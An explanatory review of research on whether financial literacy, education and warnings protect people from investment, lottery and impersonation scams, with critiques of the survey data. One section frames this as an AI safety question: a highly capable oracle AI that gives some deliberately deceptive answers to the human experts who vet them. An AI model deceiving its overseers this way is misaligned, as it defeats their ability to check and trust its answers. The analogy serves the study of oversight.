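# Expertise, financial literacy and prior warnings as protection against fraud

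## Fraud, financial literacy and the people who would guard an AI

Fraud is deliberately deceiving someone to get money or information by promising or threatening something that does not exist. "Scam" is the everyday word for fraud, and survey researchers mostly use the two words interchangeably. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines a scam more narrowly as one method of committing fraud.

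The evidence is mixed on whether financial knowledge or prior warnings protect people against fraud. In some studies, educated, financially literate or previously warned people lose money about as often as anyone else, and occasionally more often. In others, knowledge and warnings clearly help. A 2026 review, *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, describes psychological research on who is susceptible as "just emerging". The question also matters to people who work on AI safety, because one proposal for handling a very capable AI system is to let it only answer questions and have knowledgeable people vet the answers.

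### Three kinds of fraud, and what they cost

In investment fraud, a seller knowingly gives an investor false information to take their money. Kieffer and Mottola (2016), in *Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud*, list varieties including Ponzi schemes (in which the organizer pays earlier investors with later investors' deposits) and bogus oil and gas ventures. In one of their example sales pitches, the seller claims that the worst possible return is 50 percent a year and that most investors are making more than double that. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that investment scams account for about half of the money Americans report losing to fraud.

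Lottery and sweepstakes scammers tell people they have won a prize but must pay a fee or a tax before collecting it. Basaran Sahin, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns in Fraud Awareness*, quote a survey respondent's description of the scam: "You've won a sweepstakes - send us money to get your prize". The sums are usually modest; the median loss to fake prizes was $950 in *Top Ten Scams 2025*, a tally of consumer complaints.

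In an impersonation scam, the fraudster pretends to be a person, company or agency the target trusts. One victim in Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) had posted that two of her cats were missing. A caller who claimed to be from the sheriff's department transferred her to a supposed emergency veterinary clinic, which claimed to have her cat and wanted about $780 for surgery. She had doubts, but "every question I asked, they had the perfect answer for that question," she told Gallup. Her husband called the city police, who told him it was a scam. The FTC (2026) reports that some of the costliest cases start with a fake security alert from a bank. The fraudster persuades the target to move money to "protect" it, and the losses may continue until the account is empty.

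Real cases often mix the three. A romance scammer may spend months building a relationship under a false identity and then, as the FTC describes, offer to help the target invest.

According to the FTC, Americans reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, including $7.9 billion to investment scams and $3.5 billion to impostors. Gallup asked 5,173 adults whether a scammer had deceived them out of money that year. About 5.8 percent said yes, with an average loss of $4,371, which comes to roughly $68 billion when scaled up to 267 million adults. The estimate is imprecise because a few very large losses pull up the average, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Even the low end is about twice the reported figure, as would be expected when only 13 percent of the scams Gallup heard about had been reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement.

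### What financial literacy means

Financial literacy is knowledge of interest, inflation, risk and investing, and researchers measure it with a short quiz. The most widely used version has three questions. The economists Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell devised the questions, which first appeared in a national survey in 2004, according to *The Big Three Questions*, a page from IFDM, a financial education group at Stanford University.

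One question is roughly whether $100 left for five years in a savings account at 2 percent interest a year will be worth more than $102, exactly $102 or less than $102. The answer is more than $102, because the first year's interest alone brings the balance to $102, and after five years it is 100 × 1.02⁵ = $110.41. Another question is whether it is true or false that shares in one company usually give a safer return than a stock mutual fund. It is false, because a fund holds shares in many companies, so one company's collapse does it less damage. The third question is about inflation, and respondents can answer "don't know" to any of the three. Stanford IFDM's *The Big Three Explained* gives the full wording.

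Many people miss these elementary questions. In *Financial Capability in the United States*, Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025) gave a seven-question version to 25,539 US adults. The average score was 3.3, with 69 percent answering the savings question correctly but only 41 percent the one about shares. A "financially literate" person in this research is therefore someone who gets most of a basic quiz right, which takes far less knowledge than being a finance professional. Scores also depend on things unrelated to knowledge. In a randomized experiment that the FINRA Foundation, the education arm of a US brokerage regulator, reported in August 2026, answering on a smartphone lowered people's scores and led to more "don't know" answers.

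It is easy to confuse the quiz score with three other things.

- **Education.** College graduates do better than people with no college experience, at 4.1 correct answers against 2.4 in the survey by Lin and colleagues. But 4.1 out of seven leaves plenty of graduates who do badly.
- **Self-rated knowledge**, which is how much people say they know. In the same survey 64 percent gave themselves high marks for financial knowledge, and fewer than half of those people answered the question about shares correctly. Overconfidence, in this research, is a self-rating that is high relative to the quiz score.
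- **Knowledge of particular scams.** Basaran Sahin and colleagues asked 1,509 adults to list up to five schemes or tactics that fraudsters use, and also gave them the three-question quiz. People with higher scores more often named threats, impostors, identity theft and the sale of worthless goods. They were no more likely to name schemes that promise quick wealth or unexpected prizes.

That last result is odd, since knowledge of investing ought to be most useful against get-rich-quick offers. Nordqvist (2026), in *Financial knowledge does not make people immune to scams*, suggests that the quiz misses a further ability, noticing manipulation. Someone can understand shares and bonds well and still pay no attention to how an offer came to them.

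### The stages of a fraud

Three things have to happen before anyone loses money. The offer or demand has to reach the person (exposure), the person has to respond in some way (engagement), and the person has to hand over money or information (loss). So the probability of a loss is a product:

P(loss) = P(exposure) × P(engagement given exposure) × P(loss given engagement)

The second and third factors are shares of the people who reached the previous stage, not of the whole population. Of the 1,506 adults in the survey by Basaran Sahin and colleagues, 72 percent said that a fraudster had targeted them at some point in their lives. Of those, 54 percent had interacted with the fraudster, and of those who interacted, 34 percent lost money. Multiplying all three shares gives 13 percent of the sample, or 200 people. Multiplying only the last two gives the loss given exposure, the share of targeted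 people who lose money, which here is 18 percent.

The share of people who engage with a fraud and the share of those who then lose money can vary separately. For *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organization. Only 15 percent of those contacted by a fake tax collector engaged, compared with 59 percent of those who received a prize or lottery offer. Among people who engaged, the rates of loss were similar, at about one in five for the fake tax collectors and one in four for the prize and lottery offers, though the second figure rests on just 54 reports. Nearly all the difference between these two frauds was therefore in how often people engaged. With fake online purchases, more than half of the people who engaged lost money.

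Financial knowledge could raise people's chance of being contacted by a fraudster while lowering their chance of losing money once contacted. As an invented example, suppose fraudsters reach 90 percent of financially literate people and 45 percent of everyone else, because literate people more often have savings worth stealing. Of those reached, 10 percent of the literate people and 20 percent of the others lose money. Both groups would have the same overall loss rate of 9 percent. A researcher who counted only losses would conclude that literacy does nothing, even though it halves the risk for anyone a fraudster contacts.

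Something similar happens in real data on age. In a sample of 1,721 Americans aged 40 and over, Kieffer and Mottola found that each extra ten years of age raised the odds of having been an investment fraud victim by 31 percent when their model included only demographic factors. The age effect disappeared once they also controlled for personal traits and the number of fraudulent solicitations each person had received. Each additional solicitation multiplied the odds of victimization by 1.84.

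People also rarely face just one scam attempt. Gallup found that 41 percent of US adults encounter one every day. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who encounters one attempt a day and falls for only one in a thousand has about a 31 percent chance of being defrauded within a year.

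### How researchers observe each stage

**Population surveys** can cover all three stages by asking a representative sample whether a fraudster approached them, whether they responded and whether they lost anything. The answers include only what people noticed, remember and are willing to admit. Basaran Sahin and colleagues found that people who could name identity theft as a type of fraud were more likely to say that a fraudster had targeted them, and suspect that these people were simply better at recognizing an attempt. The wording of the question also affects the results. Gallup put the share of adults who lost money to a scam in 2025 at 6 percent. Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026), in *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, asked about the previous year and got 14 percent, but half of those respondents had said only that they "probably" lost money.

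**Known-victim samples** start at the last stage. Researchers compare people identified as victims in case files or complaints with non-victims. Nordqvist describes an older study of this kind, with 165 victims of lottery and investment fraud and 150 non-victims. The victims almost certainly did lose money, which is a serious advantage over a survey. But they had all passed through all three stages, so a difference between them and the comparison group could have arisen at any stage. Complaint records can be more informative when they include people who reported an attempt but lost nothing. DeLiema and colleagues had such records, in which 47 percent of respondents never engaged, 30 percent engaged without loss and 23 percent lost money. Everyone in that sample had encountered a scam, so the researchers could study the last two stages directly, though only among the sort of people who file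 complaints.

**Mock scams** are harmless imitations that let researchers control exposure and watch for engagement. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, researchers invented a government agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", and contacted older adults by mail, email and telephone about supposed unusual activity on their Social Security and Medicare files. Each letter carried a unique access code, so the team could tell who had visited the agency's website, and live agents recorded how callers behaved. The method measures real behavior rather than memory or opinion. It doesn't measure loss, since nobody pays anything, although a participant who gives personal information to a fake agency has come close. It also depends on concealment, because people who expect a test behave differently. In the research behind *Phishing vulnerability compounded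 by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, the team told participants that the study was about how well they "understand themselves and others", without mentioning that it would send them fake phishing emails (messages that imitate a trusted sender to get a click or a password).

**Hypothetical offers** are the cheapest method and the least like an actual fraud. Fontes and colleagues asked 1,004 adults whether they would invest in an opportunity that promised a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25 percent a year for five years. No honest investment can promise that, yet 63 percent said they definitely or probably would invest. In the same sample, 71 percent were confident they could spot a fraud. In *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults*, Beach, Czaja and colleagues (2020) asked people aged 60 and over to read six scam scenarios and rate how credible each one was, then converted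 the ratings into a vulnerability score from 0 to 12.

Answers like these show, at most, a readiness to engage. In the survey by Fontes and colleagues, people earning over $100,000 were more willing to take the imaginary offer than people earning under $50,000 (74 percent against 58 percent), but they had lost money to real fraud about half as often (10 percent against 19 percent). Part of the reason may be that the losses covered every kind of fraud, while the question covered only one. People with money to spare may also find it easier to say that they would invest it. And a respondent who takes "guaranteed" as a fact about the imaginary offer can reasonably say yes.

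### Oracles and gatekeepers

In discussions of AI safety, an oracle is an AI system restricted to answering questions. It cannot send money, run machinery or otherwise act directly on the world. A gatekeeper is a person who reads the oracle's answers and decides what to believe or act on. If the oracle is far more capable than any human and some of its answers are deceptive, a great deal depends on the gatekeeper, whose job already involves exposure to the deception and engagement with it. There are sensible reasons to expect experts to do well in this role. They know the subject, so they can check claims against what they have learned and notice missing steps. They can ask follow-up questions, take their time and consult colleagues. They also know from the start that the answers might be deliberately misleading, which most fraud victims do not. Much the same reasons suggest that a financially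 literate person who has heard about investment scams will keep their savings, but whether these reasons hold in either case is an open question.

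## What surveys of investment fraud victims found about knowledge and education

The claim that investment fraud victims know more about finance than other people comes from a telephone survey of 315 Americans, part of the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006). This is the older study that Nordqvist describes. NASD, which regulated US stockbrokers, became part of FINRA in 2007, and its foundation is now called the FINRA Foundation.

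The foundation released the results, titled *Off the Hook Again*, at a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) summit on seniors in July 2006 (NASD, 2006). Within a week, the trade publication WealthBriefing ran *NASD spotlights investment scams aimed at seniors* (2006), which opened with the claim that "a little financial literacy can be a dangerous thing". The researchers drew a milder conclusion, that financial literacy programs are "necessary but probably not sufficient to prevent fraud". The Library of Congress later devoted a table to the study in a review of investor literacy for the SEC.

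### The 2006 survey and its quiz

The social psychologist Anthony Pratkanis led the research team, which had expected victims to know less than non-victims. In focus groups before the survey, the non-victims sounded more confident about investing, and some victims called themselves "financially clueless". Interviewers then phoned 71 victims of investment fraud, 94 victims of lottery fraud and 150 randomly selected adults aged 45 and over. The victims' names came from law enforcement agencies through a Los Angeles call center, where volunteers phone known victims to warn them about further scams. Every victim had lost at least $1,000, and some had lost more than $1 million.

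Everyone answered eight true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. The questions came from a Washington State University study of predatory lending, according to *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud* (Shadel and Pak, 2007), a joint doctoral dissertation by two members of the team. The researchers also looked separately at 73 of the non-victims, whom they called "likely active investors". The table shows the percentage of each group who answered correctly.

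| Question and correct answer | Investment fraud victims | All non-victims | Likely active investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annual percentage rate matters most when comparing credit cards (true) | 49 | 49 | 38 |
| Which investment earned most over 40 years? (stocks) | 58 | 33 | 45 |
| Compound interest means earning interest on interest (true) | 73 | 61 | 75 |
| What does diversifying do to the risk of losing money? (reduces it) | 34 | 29 | 38 |
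| Mutual funds pay a guaranteed return (false) | 73 | 39 | 55 |
| A "no-load" mutual fund has no sales charges or other fees (false) | 45 | 21 | 23 |
| What happens to bond prices when interest rates rise? (they fall) | 54 | 27 | 36 |
| What matters most in choosing a loan? (the interest rate, not the monthly payment) | 76 | 69 | 75 |
| **Average** | **58** | **41** | **48** |

Investment fraud victims answered an average of 4.6 out of eight questions correctly, compared with 3.3 for non-victims and 2.5 for lottery fraud victims. The paper's discussion section overstates the investment victims' lead. It reports a lead of "almost 27 percentage points" over non-victims and almost 20 over active investors, but the paper's own table gives 17 and 9.

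Most of the victims' lead over non-victims came from questions about investment products. Victims were 34 points ahead on whether mutual funds guarantee a return and 27 points ahead on bond prices, but level with non-victims on credit cards. The diversification question is arguably the most useful one on the quiz for someone being urged by a stranger to put their savings into one oil well, but victims were only five points ahead on it, and two-thirds of them got it wrong.

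The interviewers gave the quiz after the fraud. People who have lost a large sum in a bogus investment have a reason to learn how real ones work, so the victims may have gained their knowledge afterwards. The survey didn't measure what they knew before the fraud. A second survey by Shadel and Pak, finished in February 2007, provides weak evidence against this explanation. It compared 125 investment fraud victims with 258 non-victims. The victims again did better on financial literacy, but they were worse at recognizing lines from con artists' sales pitches. If the experience had taught them about finance, one would expect it to have taught them more about con artists too. The second survey also makes it less likely that the original result was due to chance, although the same researchers conducted it and again started with known victims.

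### The choice of comparison group

Everyone in the investment fraud group had put money into something they took for an investment, but many of the 150 non-victims may never have invested at all. To address this, the NASD Investor Education Foundation researchers picked out the non-victims who were likely to be active investors. These people had to meet two of five criteria: having consulted a financial planner, having consulted a stockbroker, having a retirement plan beyond Social Security, having a college degree, and earning more than $75,000 a year. This filter is loose, since a graduate with a workplace pension would pass it without ever having chosen a share or a fund.

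Even so, the filter removed nearly half of the gap. The remaining nine points had a p-value of 0.059, meaning that if the two groups knew equally much, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 6 percent of the time. The researchers called this significant, though it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent cutoff. The figures reported with their test also imply about 384 people rather than 315, so they seem to have counted the active investors twice, once as a separate group and once among all non-victims. The results suggest that the victims knew at least as much as the active investors and possibly somewhat more.

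Education probably explains part of the remaining gap. Of the investment fraud victims, 69 percent had a college degree, compared with 37 percent of non-victims. In the survey by Lin and colleagues, graduates scored 24 percentage points higher than people with no college experience. If graduates had the same lead on the 2006 quiz, the difference in education alone could produce a gap of up to about eight points between victims and non-victims (0.32 × 24). The victims were also richer and more often male, and the researchers compared raw scores without adjusting for any of these differences.

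The two groups also differed in the offers they had met. Investment fraud victims were more likely than non-victims to say that, before making an investment, they had read or listened to material from sales agents they didn't know. They were also more likely to have gone to a free investment seminar. Both differences held when victims were compared with the likely active investors. The survey was also a call from a stranger, and 78 percent of the general public refused to take part, compared with 50 percent of the investment fraud victims. So the quiz scores describe who ends up as a victim overall, but they are weak evidence of whether a knowledgeable person is more or less likely to lose money once a fraudster reaches them.

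In 2011 AARP, the membership organization for older Americans, published a much larger study that it had commissioned. Interviewers spoke to 723 victims and 1,509 members of the public between May and August 2010. The victims came from law enforcement lists and included people who had lost money to investment, business opportunity and lottery fraud, according to Senior Housing News' *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study* (2011). AARP found that investment fraud victims were more likely than the public to be married, to have at least some college education and to make $50,000 or more. All three were less common among lottery fraud victims than among the public.

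Investment victims and lottery victims are so different that a researcher who combines them can easily miss a link between knowledge and fraud. If the 71 investment victims and 94 lottery victims in the 2006 survey had been combined, their average quiz score would have been 43 percent, against 41 percent for the non-victims. This would have suggested that financial knowledge has no connection with fraud, even though one kind of victim scored well above the public and the other well below. Some of the surveys that find no link between knowledge and fraud in general may be averaging over groups like these.

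AARP interviewed victims after the fraud, but this timing matters less for its findings on education than it would for scores on a finance quiz, because few people earn a degree in later life as a result of being defrauded. Income is a less reliable guide, since a serious loss can reduce it. Differences in exposure to sales pitches are still a problem. Among people aged 50 and over, 65 percent of victims and 52 percent of the public said they put themselves in two or more kinds of sales situation, such as attending a presentation in return for a free meal or letting salespeople into their home. The older victims were also more interested in an investment with a guaranteed return and less likely to check a business's references before hiring it.

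Investment fraud victims are better compared with other investors than with the general population. *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (DeLiema, Shadel and colleagues, 2020) compared 214 known victims from an AARP database with 813 general investors reached by dialing random telephone numbers. The interviews took place in August and September 2016. The paper notes that earlier work had found victims to be of higher socioeconomic status than the US population. The demographic differences it highlights between victims and other investors are that victims were older and more often male. Education is not among them, as one would expect if the education gap in the earlier surveys was mainly between people who invest and people who don't.

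The differences they do emphasize are in attitudes and trading habits. Victims were more materialistic, traded stocks more often and bought more investments through unsolicited calls, emails, television advertisements and "free lunch" seminars. They were less likely to invest because someone they knew had recommended it. AARP, which published its own account of the survey, gives some of the figures:

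- 60 percent of victims agreed that acquiring money is among the most important achievements in life, compared with 41 percent of general investors.
- 48 percent of victims thought the most profitable returns often come from investments the government doesn't regulate, compared with 30 percent.
- 42 percent of victims made five or more investment decisions a year, compared with 11 percent.
- 58 percent of victims received at least one investment sales call a month, compared with 32 percent.

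The third of these could matter a great deal, because someone who makes many investment decisions has many chances to make a bad one, even if they judge each offer as well as anyone else. Knowledgeable investors may well trade the most. *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims* (Rand, McCrae and Martin, 2024) found that financially literate investors traded more often than overconfident ones and held more of their portfolio in stocks. The overconfident investors favored background checks on investment professionals, but the literate ones did not. Rand and colleagues studied ordinary investors, not victims, so this is only a plausible way that knowledge could increase exposure to fraud.

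The sales calls are harder to interpret, since the researchers asked about them after the fraud. A con artist whom Shadel and Pak interviewed told them that "the hottest leads are the people that just lost money", and fraudsters pay extra for lists of such people. Some of the victims' calls may therefore have resulted from the fraud. Attitudes can also change after a fraud, although losing money to a swindler seems unlikely to make someone more enthusiastic about unregulated investments.

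Lokanan and Liu (2021), in *Predicting Fraud Victimization Using Classical Machine Learning*, used Canadian disciplinary records to compare victims and non-victims who had dealt with the same sort of adviser. The records were decisions by IIROC, the body that then regulated Canada's investment dealers. The researchers identified 4,575 victims in 235 cases, but most of the records lacked information they needed, so their statistical model used only 383 people from 187 cases. They classed 289 of these people as victims and 94 as non-victims, and graded each person's investment knowledge as poor, moderate or good from the descriptions in the decisions.

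In the model, poor investment knowledge was associated with 0.45 times the odds of being a victim. Lokanan and Liu describe this as a 55 percent fall in the probability, but it is a fall in the odds. In a group where three-quarters are victims, the odds are 3 to 1. Multiplying by 0.45 gives 1.35 to 1, so the probability would fall from 75 percent to 57 percent. That is still a large difference, and the result agrees with the American surveys. Yet in their abstract and conclusion, Lokanan and Liu describe the typical victim as someone with *poor* financial knowledge. They explain the model's result by saying that knowledgeable investors rely on their own judgment. But they never reconcile that result with their summary, so other writers can cite the paper for either view.

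Lokanan and Liu's study is weak evidence on whether investment knowledge protects people from fraud. It defines a victim as someone who suffered economic harm from an adviser's actions, but the people it classes as non-victims had larger average losses than the victims, so it is hard to tell what separates the two groups. The researchers also balanced the group sizes by generating artificial non-victims, interpolating between the real ones. This can help a predictive model, but it adds no information about real investors. The knowledge ratings come from documents that a disciplinary panel wrote after the misconduct. In one decision, the panel stressed that the client relied on the adviser's recommendations without understanding them, because she "had limited investment knowledge". A panel has more reason to record limited knowledge for some clients than for others.

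Much of the misconduct in these cases was also unlike the frauds in the American surveys. One adviser put a client he had known for two weeks into a plan that didn't suit her age or her prospects of earning more. Such advice can ruin someone, but the investments were real. The victims look different too. Women's odds of victimization in the model were about 14 times men's, whereas known US victims of investment fraud are mostly men. In an earlier study of Canadian cases from 1984 to 2008, *The demographic profile of victims of investment fraud*, Lokanan found that victims were not particularly rich and that many had borrowed money to invest.

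### Showing everyone the same pitch

An experiment can remove differences in exposure by showing everyone the same offers. For *Older and wiser*, Mueller, Wood and colleagues (2020) recruited 281 people aged 18 to 82 through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays people for small online tasks. The participants read two mock investment pitches based on earlier FINRA research and said how willing they would be to respond and how risky the offers seemed. They also took tests of decision-making and emotional intelligence. They suffered no real loss between seeing the offers and having their education and skills measured.

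Education was almost unrelated to susceptibility, with a correlation of 0.04 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 281 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.16, so any true relationship is probably weak and could go in either direction. Decision-making skill did not predict interest in the pitches either. People who scored higher on a test of emotional intelligence were less susceptible, which fits Nordqvist's suggestion that protection depends partly on noticing manipulation.

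Mueller and colleagues also found that younger participants were more susceptible than older ones, by a little over half a standard deviation, and saw less risk in the offers. Known victims, however, tend to be older than other investors. The difference may arise because older people resist a given pitch better but receive more pitches, or because they lose larger sums and so come to investigators' attention more often. People in their sixties and seventies who do paid tasks on Mechanical Turk may also be unusually wary of online offers. The offers were hypothetical, so nobody had to decide whether to send real money to a persuasive caller. The experiment had no finance quiz, so it could not show whether knowing about bonds and mutual funds would have helped.

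### Measuring people before the fraud

Researchers can tell whether a characteristic preceded a real fraud if they have data on people from before the fraud happened. *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization* (DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues, 2018) used the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews a large sample of Americans over 50 every two years. In 2008, 2010 and 2012, participants filled in a questionnaire that asked whether they had been victims of fraud in the past five years. For characteristics that can change, such as wealth and cognitive ability, the researchers used data from an interview six years before the questionnaire, which was before any fraud they were counting.

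When the three years were combined, better-educated people reported fraud significantly more often. This supports the older surveys, because the sample was not drawn from police lists and education is very unlikely to be a consequence of the fraud. But the question covered fraud of every kind, and educated people may be more likely to recognize a fraud or to mention it. The pattern was also unstable, since no characteristic reliably predicted fraud in all three years.

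*Financial Fraud Among Older Americans*, a further analysis of the Health and Retirement Study, examined investment fraud separately and found that financial literacy was not a significant predictor of victimization. The researchers concluded that no single factor predicts victimization across different types of fraud, "even within the category of investment fraud". The non-significant result does not rule out a modest effect in either direction, but it does not support the idea that literacy increases the risk of being defrauded.

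The best-supported finding is that known victims of investment fraud in the US tend to be better educated than the general public and do at least as well on a finance quiz taken after the fraud. There is little evidence that they know more than other investors. They differ more clearly from other investors in how often they trade and how they come across their investments. None of the American surveys tracked how more and less knowledgeable people responded to the same real offer, so financial literacy may still protect investors once a fraudster reaches them.

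## Lottery letters, deceptive advertisements and impersonation calls

Known victims of lottery fraud, unlike known victims of investment fraud, scored lower than the public on the 2006 finance quiz and had less education than the public in AARP's 2011 study. This could mean that less knowledgeable people are easier to fool with a prize, or only that they receive more prize letters. To test which explanation is right, researchers have exposed everyone in a study to the same scam.

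### A letter about a $50,000 prize

For *Call to Claim your Prize*, Wood, Liu and colleagues wrote a sweepstakes letter modelled on 25 real ones that had drawn in victims. They couldn't use the real letters because those belonged to active investigations in Los Angeles. They wrote that the reader had won and needed to call an "activation number" to claim the money.

In the first experiment, 211 adults recruited through Mechanical Turk read the letter and rated how likely they were to call. Some versions named Target, Costco and Walmart as the source of the reader's details, while others mentioned only a "vendor", and some set a deadline. Forty-nine percent of participants showed some willingness to call, compared with the 5 to 10 percent the researchers had expected. The version they read made no significant difference overall. When asked about the risks, 61 percent wrote that the letter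 could be a scam. Because the 49 and 61 percent add up to 110 percent, at least about one participant in ten suspected a scam and was willing to call anyway.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 291 adults to a letter with no activation fee, a $5 fee or a $100 fee. Across the three groups, 26 percent were willing to call and pay any fee, down from 49 percent in the first experiment. Average willingness on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.2 with no fee, 2.5 with the $5 fee and 2.4 with the $100 fee, so a fee put people off but its size hardly mattered. The fee can't explain the whole drop from the first experiment, though. That experiment had no fee, and its percentages imply an average of at least 3.5, higher than the 3.2 in the second experiment's no-fee group.

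People with more education were less willing to call in both experiments. In the second, 46 percent of those who were "very likely" to call had stopped at high school, compared with 26 percent of everyone else. But the relationship was weak, with education explaining only 2 to 3 percent of the variation in willingness. When the analysis includes people's ratings of the letter's risks and benefits, the relationship disappears in the first experiment and is unclear in the second. Wood and colleagues write that educated people in the second experiment were still less willing to call, but their table of results has the opposite sign. Even if the relationship disappeared in both, education could still be useful, because it may work by helping people see the risk.

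Numeracy (skill with numbers) did not significantly predict willingness to call. The researchers asked people how comfortable they were with fractions and percentages, and gave them three short puzzles. One puzzle was to work out the size of a class in which one student has both the 15th highest and the 15th lowest mark (the answer is 29). In the second experiment, people who did better on the puzzles were slightly less willing to call, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers point out that the letter gave readers nothing to calculate.

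Willingness to call depended much more on how people saw the offer. In the first experiment, ratings of its benefits alone explained 41 percent of the variation, and ratings of its risks alone explained 28 percent. Participants gave these ratings after saying whether they would call, so some may have adjusted them to match. But the ratings fit participants' written comments. Most saw that the letter might be a scam, and many seem to have thought that a chance at the money was worth a phone call. Wood and colleagues suggest that these people did not know how the scam continues. Fraudsters buy and sell lists of people who respond, and the first small request prepares the target for larger ones.

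When everyone in the experiments read the same letter, less educated participants were still more willing to call. This makes it less likely that the education gap among known lottery victims only reflects who gets the letters. The correlation between education and willingness to call was roughly −0.15, whereas Mueller and colleagues found almost no correlation for investment pitches in a similar online sample. However, the participants were very different from typical lottery victims. Their average age was in the mid to late thirties, compared with 72 for the lottery victims in AARP's study, according to *Mass-Market Consumer Fraud* (Anderson, 2016).

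### Advertisements that are too good to be true

Anderson, an economist at the FTC, worked on two studies of deceptive advertising. In the first, *Fraudulent Advertising Susceptibility* (McAlvanah, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), 254 people, mostly students at George Mason University, judged mock print advertisements. Four made claims like those in the FTC's fraud cases. They offered a pill to take off up to ten pounds a week, a very well-paid job from home, a memory-boosting drink, and a "free" vacation in Cancun with "government taxes" to pay in advance. Another four sold similar products without the outlandish claims, and four were ordinary advertisements for things like pizza and a fleece blanket.

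Each participant saw eight advertisements, two of them implausible, and rated how believable, truthful and deceptive each one was. The researchers averaged these ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 7. The implausible advertisements scored 2.4 on average, their plausible counterparts 4.4 and the ordinary ones 5.1, so people could generally tell which advertisements were implausible.

For the second study, Anderson showed advertisements for the pill, the job and the vacation, or their plausible counterparts, to 5,016 members of a US internet panel. He asked how likely they would be to buy if they came across the offer in an email or on a flyer. Between 7 and 12 percent said they were very likely to buy the dubious products. Nobody had to pay, but the answers seem related to real behavior. People who said they were very likely to buy the pill were also more likely to have recently bought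 a product that promised easy weight loss and didn't deliver it.

Participants in both studies took several short tests. The consumer literacy test had four questions in the first study and seven in the second, including four from the FINRA Foundation's finance quiz. The cognitive reflection test has three questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. The best known is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The obvious answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. The table shows how each trait was related to falling for the implausible advertisements when the other traits were held constant.

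| Trait | 2015 study: change in credibility score (1 to 7) | 2016 study: change in share very likely to buy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One more consumer literacy question right | −0.17 | −0.9 |
| One more "don't know" on that test | no clear link | −1.3 |
| One more reflection question right | +0.23 | −1.0 |
| Better general arithmetic | no clear link | higher in the top skill group |
| Harder question about a gamble right | +0.52 | no clear link |
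| Overestimating one's rank on the number questions by one group | +0.30 | +1.9 |
| One more point of skepticism in suspicious situations | −0.53 | −2.1 |

The researchers in the 2015 study had expected numerate and reflective people to find the implausible advertisements less credible, but these people found them more credible. The numeracy result comes mainly from one question, about the expected gain from a gamble that could either win or lose money, which 36 percent of participants answered correctly. The link was clear among graduate students but not among undergraduates. The participants were also unusually good at arithmetic, with 51 percent in the top skill group, compared with 7 percent of US adults in an FTC survey. An increase of half a point from an average of 2.4 still leaves an advertisement well on the not-credible side of the scale. But people who answered the gamble question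 correctly were also more likely to rate an implausible advertisement 5 or higher, so the effect was not limited to how strongly people disbelieved the advertisements.

Some of the numeracy result may come from the way McAlvanah and colleagues measured overconfidence. They subtracted the number of questions people got right from the number they thought they had got right. If two people are equally overconfident, the one who scored higher must also have guessed a higher score. Comparing people with the same overconfidence therefore partly means comparing people with high and low opinions of themselves. When the researchers left overconfidence out of the analysis, the effects of numeracy and reflection shrank but remained statistically significant. They speculate that some people are good with numbers but insensitive to the wording and visual cues that give a fraud away, or that reflective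 people talk themselves into offers that others dismiss at once.

Anderson's larger and more varied sample supports only part of this. People who did better on the reflection test were less likely to say they would buy, the reverse of the earlier finding. The most numerate group was again more willing to buy, but no more likely to find the advertisements credible. The FTC's 2011 survey of actual fraud found that people with limited numerical skills were more likely to have been victims. Skill with numbers doesn't seem to protect people dependably against false advertising, but there is little reason to think it makes them easier to defraud.

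Consumer literacy has a better record of protecting people against fraud. In Anderson's statistical model, an otherwise average person who got all seven questions wrong had a 13.8 percent chance of being very likely to buy a dubious product. Someone who got none wrong, whether by answering correctly or by saying "don't know", had a chance of between 3.3 and 5.7 percent. "Don't know" was at least as good a sign as a correct answer. People who overestimated their rank by the maximum of three quarters had a 12.5 percent chance, compared with 5.4 percent for those who judged it correctly.

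The single question that best predicted resistance was, surprisingly, about compound interest, which has nothing to do with diet pills or vacations. Knowledge that seems more relevant, such as how much a customer owes when someone misuses their credit card, did not significantly predict resistance. Perhaps people who do well on the finance questions also tend to check claims before accepting them. Formal education was not significantly linked to willingness to buy.

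Financially literate people may also be harder to sell to in general. In Anderson's study, people with higher literacy were also less interested in buying the plausible products, and this effect did not differ significantly from the effect for the dubious ones. The 2015 study is more encouraging, because literate participants found the ordinary advertisements more credible and the implausible ones less credible, as one would expect if they could tell the two apart rather than distrusting everything.

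In Anderson's study, skepticism best predicted resistance to dubious offers when it was selective. He measured how much more people doubted claims in suspicious settings, such as a late-night infomercial or an offer that expires today, than in safe ones, such as a sale at the local grocery store. His model estimated that the participant with the lowest score had a 26.6 percent chance of being very likely to buy a dubious product, compared with 2.1 percent for someone with the highest possible score. For plausible products, the chances were 20.7 and 8.5 percent, a gap half as large. Selective skeptics were also more likely than others to find the plausible advertisements very credible. But asking people whether they believe suspicious offers and then showing them a suspicious offer is close to measuring the same thing twice. The result shows that wariness carries over from one offer to another,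 but it doesn't show how people become wary.

### A call from a fake government agency

The target of an impersonation call has to judge whether the caller is who they claim to be, rather than assess a prize or product. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* tested this with an invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force". The 644 people contacted lived in the Chicago area and were already taking part in a long-running study of aging. They averaged almost 86 years of age and 16 years of education, and 82 of them had dementia.

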